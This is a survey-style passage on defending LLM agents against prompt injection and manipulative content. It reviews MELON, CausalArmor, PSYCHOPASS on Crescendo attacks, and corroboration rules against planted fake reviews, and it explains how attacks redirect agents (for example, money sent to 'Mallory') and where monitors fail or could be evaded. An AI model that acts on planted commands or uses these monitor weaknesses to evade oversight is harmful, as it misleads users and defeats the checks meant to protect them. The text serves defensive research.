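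Some texts steer a model only in combination, like the two pages about the clinic's move. Wang, Zou and colleagues planted such pairs and traced the answers of GPT-4o mini. Giving the model each text alone found 36% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 91%. AttnTrace did about as well as TracLLM on such pairs in tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

The tone of a conversation is harder still. If 100 messages each add 0.05 to the log-odds of some behavior, together they could raise its probability from 0.7% to 50%. Removing one message would then lower it only to 48.75%, and detecting that change by sampling would take about 25,000 answers per condition. A few samples would reveal the effect of removing all 100 messages, but this would show only that the conversation as a whole changed the model's behavior, and there may be no single message responsible for the change.

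### Running an agent without the user's request

Agents allow a different comparison, because an agent's actions are supposed to depend on what the user asked for. If someone asks for a summary of their emails and the agent tries to send money, an investigator can hide the user's request and run the agent again on the same emails. If the agent still tries to send the money, something in the emails probably caused it.

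*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea, called *masked re-execution*, into a defense. Before each action, MELON runs the agent a second time on everything its tools have returned, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarize the content and carry out any instructions it contains. It then compares the tool calls from the two runs and stops the agent if a call in one is very similar to a call in the other. It also stores earlier calls from the second run for comparison, because an agent without the user's task may act on a planted command sooner.

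In tests on AgentDojo, the simulation of office work that Liu used to test classifiers, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of planted command against GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. The success rate of the most effective kind fell from 51.03% to 0.95%. But MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 80% to 68%.

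MELON also raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these alarms justified because nobody had checked the instructions. But to the user, working through a to-do list is an ordinary job for an assistant.

Such false alarms matter because real attacks are rare. In a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses cited by Zendel and colleagues, Khodayari and colleagues found injected commands on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. If agents encounter attacks at about that rate, nearly all of MELON's alerts would be false.

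The paper calls MELON provable because the chance of error should fall rapidly as more masked runs, with different neutral requests, vote on whether to raise an alarm. If the average score is 0.2 away from the threshold, the bound on the error with 100 runs is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. The bound assumes that the runs' errors are independent, but the same model would read the same emails each time, so if one run misunderstood them, many of the others probably would too.

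More importantly, MELON is designed to detect instructions. A false review of a surf school contains none, so the second run has no reason to book anything. The original run books the attacker's school because the user asked for a surf school and the review made that one look best. Because the two runs differ, MELON treats the booking as legitimate. An analysis of 66 attacks that MELON missed found that 48 worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare.

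### Influence and permission

Other defenses compare how much the user and the outside text each contributed to an action. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this whenever an agent is about to do something risky, such as send a message or run a program. They define the influence of a piece of context X on an action Y as

Δ(X) = log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X)

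Suppose a user asks an agent to send $50 to Alice and supplies Alice's account number. The agent proposes the transfer with 80% probability. That probability falls to 10% without the user's request and to 70% without an unrelated email. The request's influence is log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08, and the email's is log(0.8/0.7) = 0.13.

Now suppose the email contains a command to send the money to Mallory, and the agent proposes to do so with 80% probability. Removing the user's request lowers this only to 75%, but removing the email lowers it to 1%. The request's influence is 0.06 and the email's is 4.38. CausalArmor would remove the suspicious part of the email, delete any reasoning the agent based on it, and let the agent decide again. A smaller model measures these influences to save compute. According to the paper, the attack success rate fell close to zero on two benchmarks, while ordinary tasks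 ran almost as well as without the defense.

Detection is harder when legitimate information has to influence an action. If the user asks for the transfer but leaves out the account number, the agent looks it up in an address book. It can't make the transfer without the address book, so the address book has a large influence on the action, much like the malicious email.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influence Is Not Authority*. They wrote 24 pairs of cases in which the user authorized the same action and the agent took it, but a necessary detail came from the user in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other. They rebuilt CausalArmor's measure from its published description because the code wasn't available. Moving the detail from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, whichever of two models did the scoring. On average,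 this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorized action with an unauthorized one.

No threshold solved the problem, and one strict enough to avoid every false alarm missed most of the unauthorized actions. The constructed pairs also resemble ordinary work. In harmless benchmark tasks, the user's words had the most influence on 75% of the relevant actions when the user had supplied the necessary detail, and on 16.7% when the agent had to find it.

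Two finished defenses interfered with legitimate work. AgentWatcher, which applies written rules to the text that most influenced an action, reduced attack success from 16% to 0% in one test, but task completion also fell, from 60% to 28%. In the matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in complete runs of 14 other tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, reducing the rate of the unauthorized outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%.

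Some defenses try to separate text that informs an agent from text that controls it. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether the user's task would still justify an action if outside text could supply only evidence and details. *AgentSentry* (2026) doesn't treat an ordinary factual claim as control merely because it mentions a possible action. This is sensible because agents need facts, but false claims can still steer them.

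The comparison can't identify manipulation by itself, because a true report can change an answer as much as a false one. But it can show which of 40 comments determined the answer, and checking one comment is much easier than checking all 40.

### Following the course of a conversation

A detector can also score how a conversation develops. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tested this on Crescendo attacks, in which the attacker begins with mild questions and asks for a little more each time. They turned every message into a list of numbers representing its content, so a conversation became a path through a space with thousands of dimensions.

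They then described the shape of the path. Its length is the sum of the distances between consecutive messages, its displacement is the distance from the first message to the last, and its directness is displacement divided by length. If four messages lay on a line at 0, 3, 1 and 5, the length would be 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, the displacement 5 and the directness 0.56. They also measured sudden jumps and long runs in one direction, and used all of these measures in a simple classifier to predict whether an attack would succeed.

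On 7,525 attacks against four models, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.991, but this came almost entirely from the number of turns. A successful attack ended as soon as it worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed one ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's input made no difference, because a path with more messages is also longer. A monitor couldn't use the final number of turns during a live conversation, because that number isn't available until the conversation ends.

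When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to 0.65–0.70. Between 29% and 32% of the classifier's alerts were correct. Flagging every conversation would have been correct 21.9% of the time, because that share of these attacks succeeded. The published figures imply that the classifier also flagged 40–46% of the failed attacks.

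The six-turn comparison controls for length, but it excludes most of the successful attacks, since only about 640 of roughly 5,200 lasted six turns. It therefore provides little evidence about the quick attacks that a monitor would most need to catch.

From the first two turns, the classifier predicted the outcome slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that judges content, scored 0.49 on the first four turns, which is no better than chance. This isn't quite a failure, because Llama Guard is designed to recognize harmful content and these attacks are designed to avoid any until the end.

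All the conversations in the study were attacks, so the experiment tested whether a classifier can tell successful attacks from failed ones. It doesn't show whether the classifier can tell an attack from a chemistry student's increasingly specific questions, and it gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary users. The study also covers only Crescendo, and Ozmen and Majumdar don't settle whether the same patterns appear in other attacks.

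Qiu and Li's detector, which reads the accumulated text, flagged 22% of harmless conversations. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, which also reads the text, did much worse on attacks written by people than on ones generated from templates. Good results on a familiar kind of attack are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a new kind.

Checking a conversation after every message also gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check and independent errors, the monitor would flag 39% of harmless conversations within 50 messages. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that figure, but a company should still measure false alarms per conversation as well as per message.

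For detecting unintended drift, tracking the model's behavior may work better than tracking the path of the messages. *ContextEcho* does this by questioning copies of a session. This approach requires no theory of what an attack looks like, but deciding which changes matter is difficult, since a user who has spent an hour writing a comic novel with a model probably wants it to sound different.

### Who wrote it, and who else agrees

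Review websites faced the problem of persuasive false text long before language models could write it. Zendel and colleagues recount that detection moved from suspicious wording toward the behavior of the accounts behind the reviews, because people write fake reviews to read like real ones. In 2013, Mukherjee and colleagues found that reviewers' behavior was a much better guide than language to which reviews Yelp had filtered out. That result may partly reflect how Yelp's filter worked, since the study treated the filter's decisions as the correct answers.

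Later detectors used links between accounts. If 12 accounts that normally have nothing in common all review the same three surf schools within a week, they may belong to one person, however different their reviews sound. Cao and colleagues built a detector for such groups in 2021. Dou and colleagues had earlier designed one that connects reviews through shared users and products, to catch fraudsters who imitate ordinary accounts. Building dozens of convincing accounts takes much longer than rewording a review.

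An agent usually can't see this information. It may see a username and a date, while the website's operator knows the account's age, what else it has reviewed and which other accounts behave like it. Zendel and colleagues suggest that websites could share these signals with agents.

In the meantime, they tested a simpler rule that uses only the text on the page. A system prompt told the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it were very similar in wording, timing or structure. The agent could mention an unverified claim, but it needed independent support before rejecting a provider because of it. They tried the rule on 450 answers about jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours:

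| Model | Chose the attacker's listing without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 64.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.0% | 8.7% |
| All three | 68.4% | 3.6% |

The models rejected a legitimate provider over a hazard in 90.9% of answers without the rule and 4.0% with it. The rule is a few lines of text and requires no retraining.

The test conditions favored the corroboration rule, though. All the planted warnings followed one outline, so they were unusually easy to recognize as a group. The prompt also told the agent that the content might include coordinated or promotional claims, which may explain part of the rule's apparent effect. Testing the same prompt without the rule would show how much. The rule also covers only claims about safety, whereas false endorsements and invented comparisons had often worked just as well on the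 same models. Zendel and colleagues didn't test whether a broader rule would stop those.

### When the support is manufactured

Independence matters because a repeated claim adds evidence only if the sources could have disagreed. Suppose 1% of tour operators are dangerous, and a report of danger is ten times as likely for a dangerous operator as for a safe one. One report raises the probability from 1% to about 9%. A second independent report raises it to 50%, and a third to 91%. If one person wrote all three, the probability should stay near 9%.

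An attacker who knows the rule can try to make one person look like three. Zendel and colleagues expect attackers to do this by spreading the same hazard across more accounts and websites and varying the wording more, but they didn't test it. The 3.6% therefore applies only to an attacker who doesn't adapt. Chen and colleagues found that three planted sources that seemed independent persuaded Gemini 3 Flash about twice as often as one did, so agents that already give weight to corroboration can be vulnerable to fake corroboration.

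Genuine websites can also repeat a false claim without endorsing it, as the BBC did when it reported on the invented hot dog contest. An agent that only counts the websites mentioning a claim would treat the BBC's article as support. The agent needs to check where each website got its information and whether it endorses the claim.

The rule can also lead an agent to give too little weight to a genuine warning. In the tour operator example, a single honest report leaves a 9% chance that the operator is dangerous. That may be enough for a cautious traveler to choose someone else, but an agent following the rule would keep considering that operator.

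Recording where information came from, known as its *provenance*, would help an agent count sources accurately, especially when it saves notes for later. If an agent reads a forum post on Monday, saves the claim, and finds the same post again on Friday, it may count the note and the post as two sources. Attaching a record of the source to the note would prevent this, as long as the agent keeps that record when it summarizes its memory.

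However, provenance can't show whether a claim is true. Agent-Sentry is a defense that tracks where the details of an action come from. Ahad and colleagues report its developers' observation that when users leave much of the work to the agent, every detail of a harmless action may come from an untrusted source. The record is then accurate but looks the same as the record of an attack.

### Matching the method to the steering

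The four kinds of content that can steer a model without a command leave different traces, so they call for different detection methods. The entries on tone and on the model's own outputs are inferred from how the methods work, because the detector tests in this section mostly used planted text or deliberate jailbreaks.

| What steers the model | Comparing answers with and without it | Following the conversation | Checking sources |
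|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of behavior | Works if the whole set of examples is removed | Can help if the examples build up over many turns | Shows who supplied the examples, but there may be no claim to check |
| A false claim | Finds the claim that decided the answer, but not whether it is false | Little help if the claim arrives in one document | The most suitable method, if independent sources exist |
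| Topic and tone | Shows the effect of the whole conversation, but rarely of one message | The most suitable method, with a high risk of false alarms | Little help, because there is usually no claim to check |
| The model's own earlier outputs | Works if the outputs are removed or corrected | Can show when the behavior changed | Can trace a mistaken statement back to the model |

The methods are more useful together. For a recommendation based on 40 reviews, attribution could identify the few that influenced it most, and the agent could then check who wrote them and look for independent support. Attribution would have to remove similar reviews as a group, or it might miss a coordinated campaign. To trace an agent's own mistake, a developer could correct the suspicious step in a copy of the run, rerun the later steps and see whether they change. If the agent based a budget on a wrong total,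 for instance, this would show how far the error had spread.
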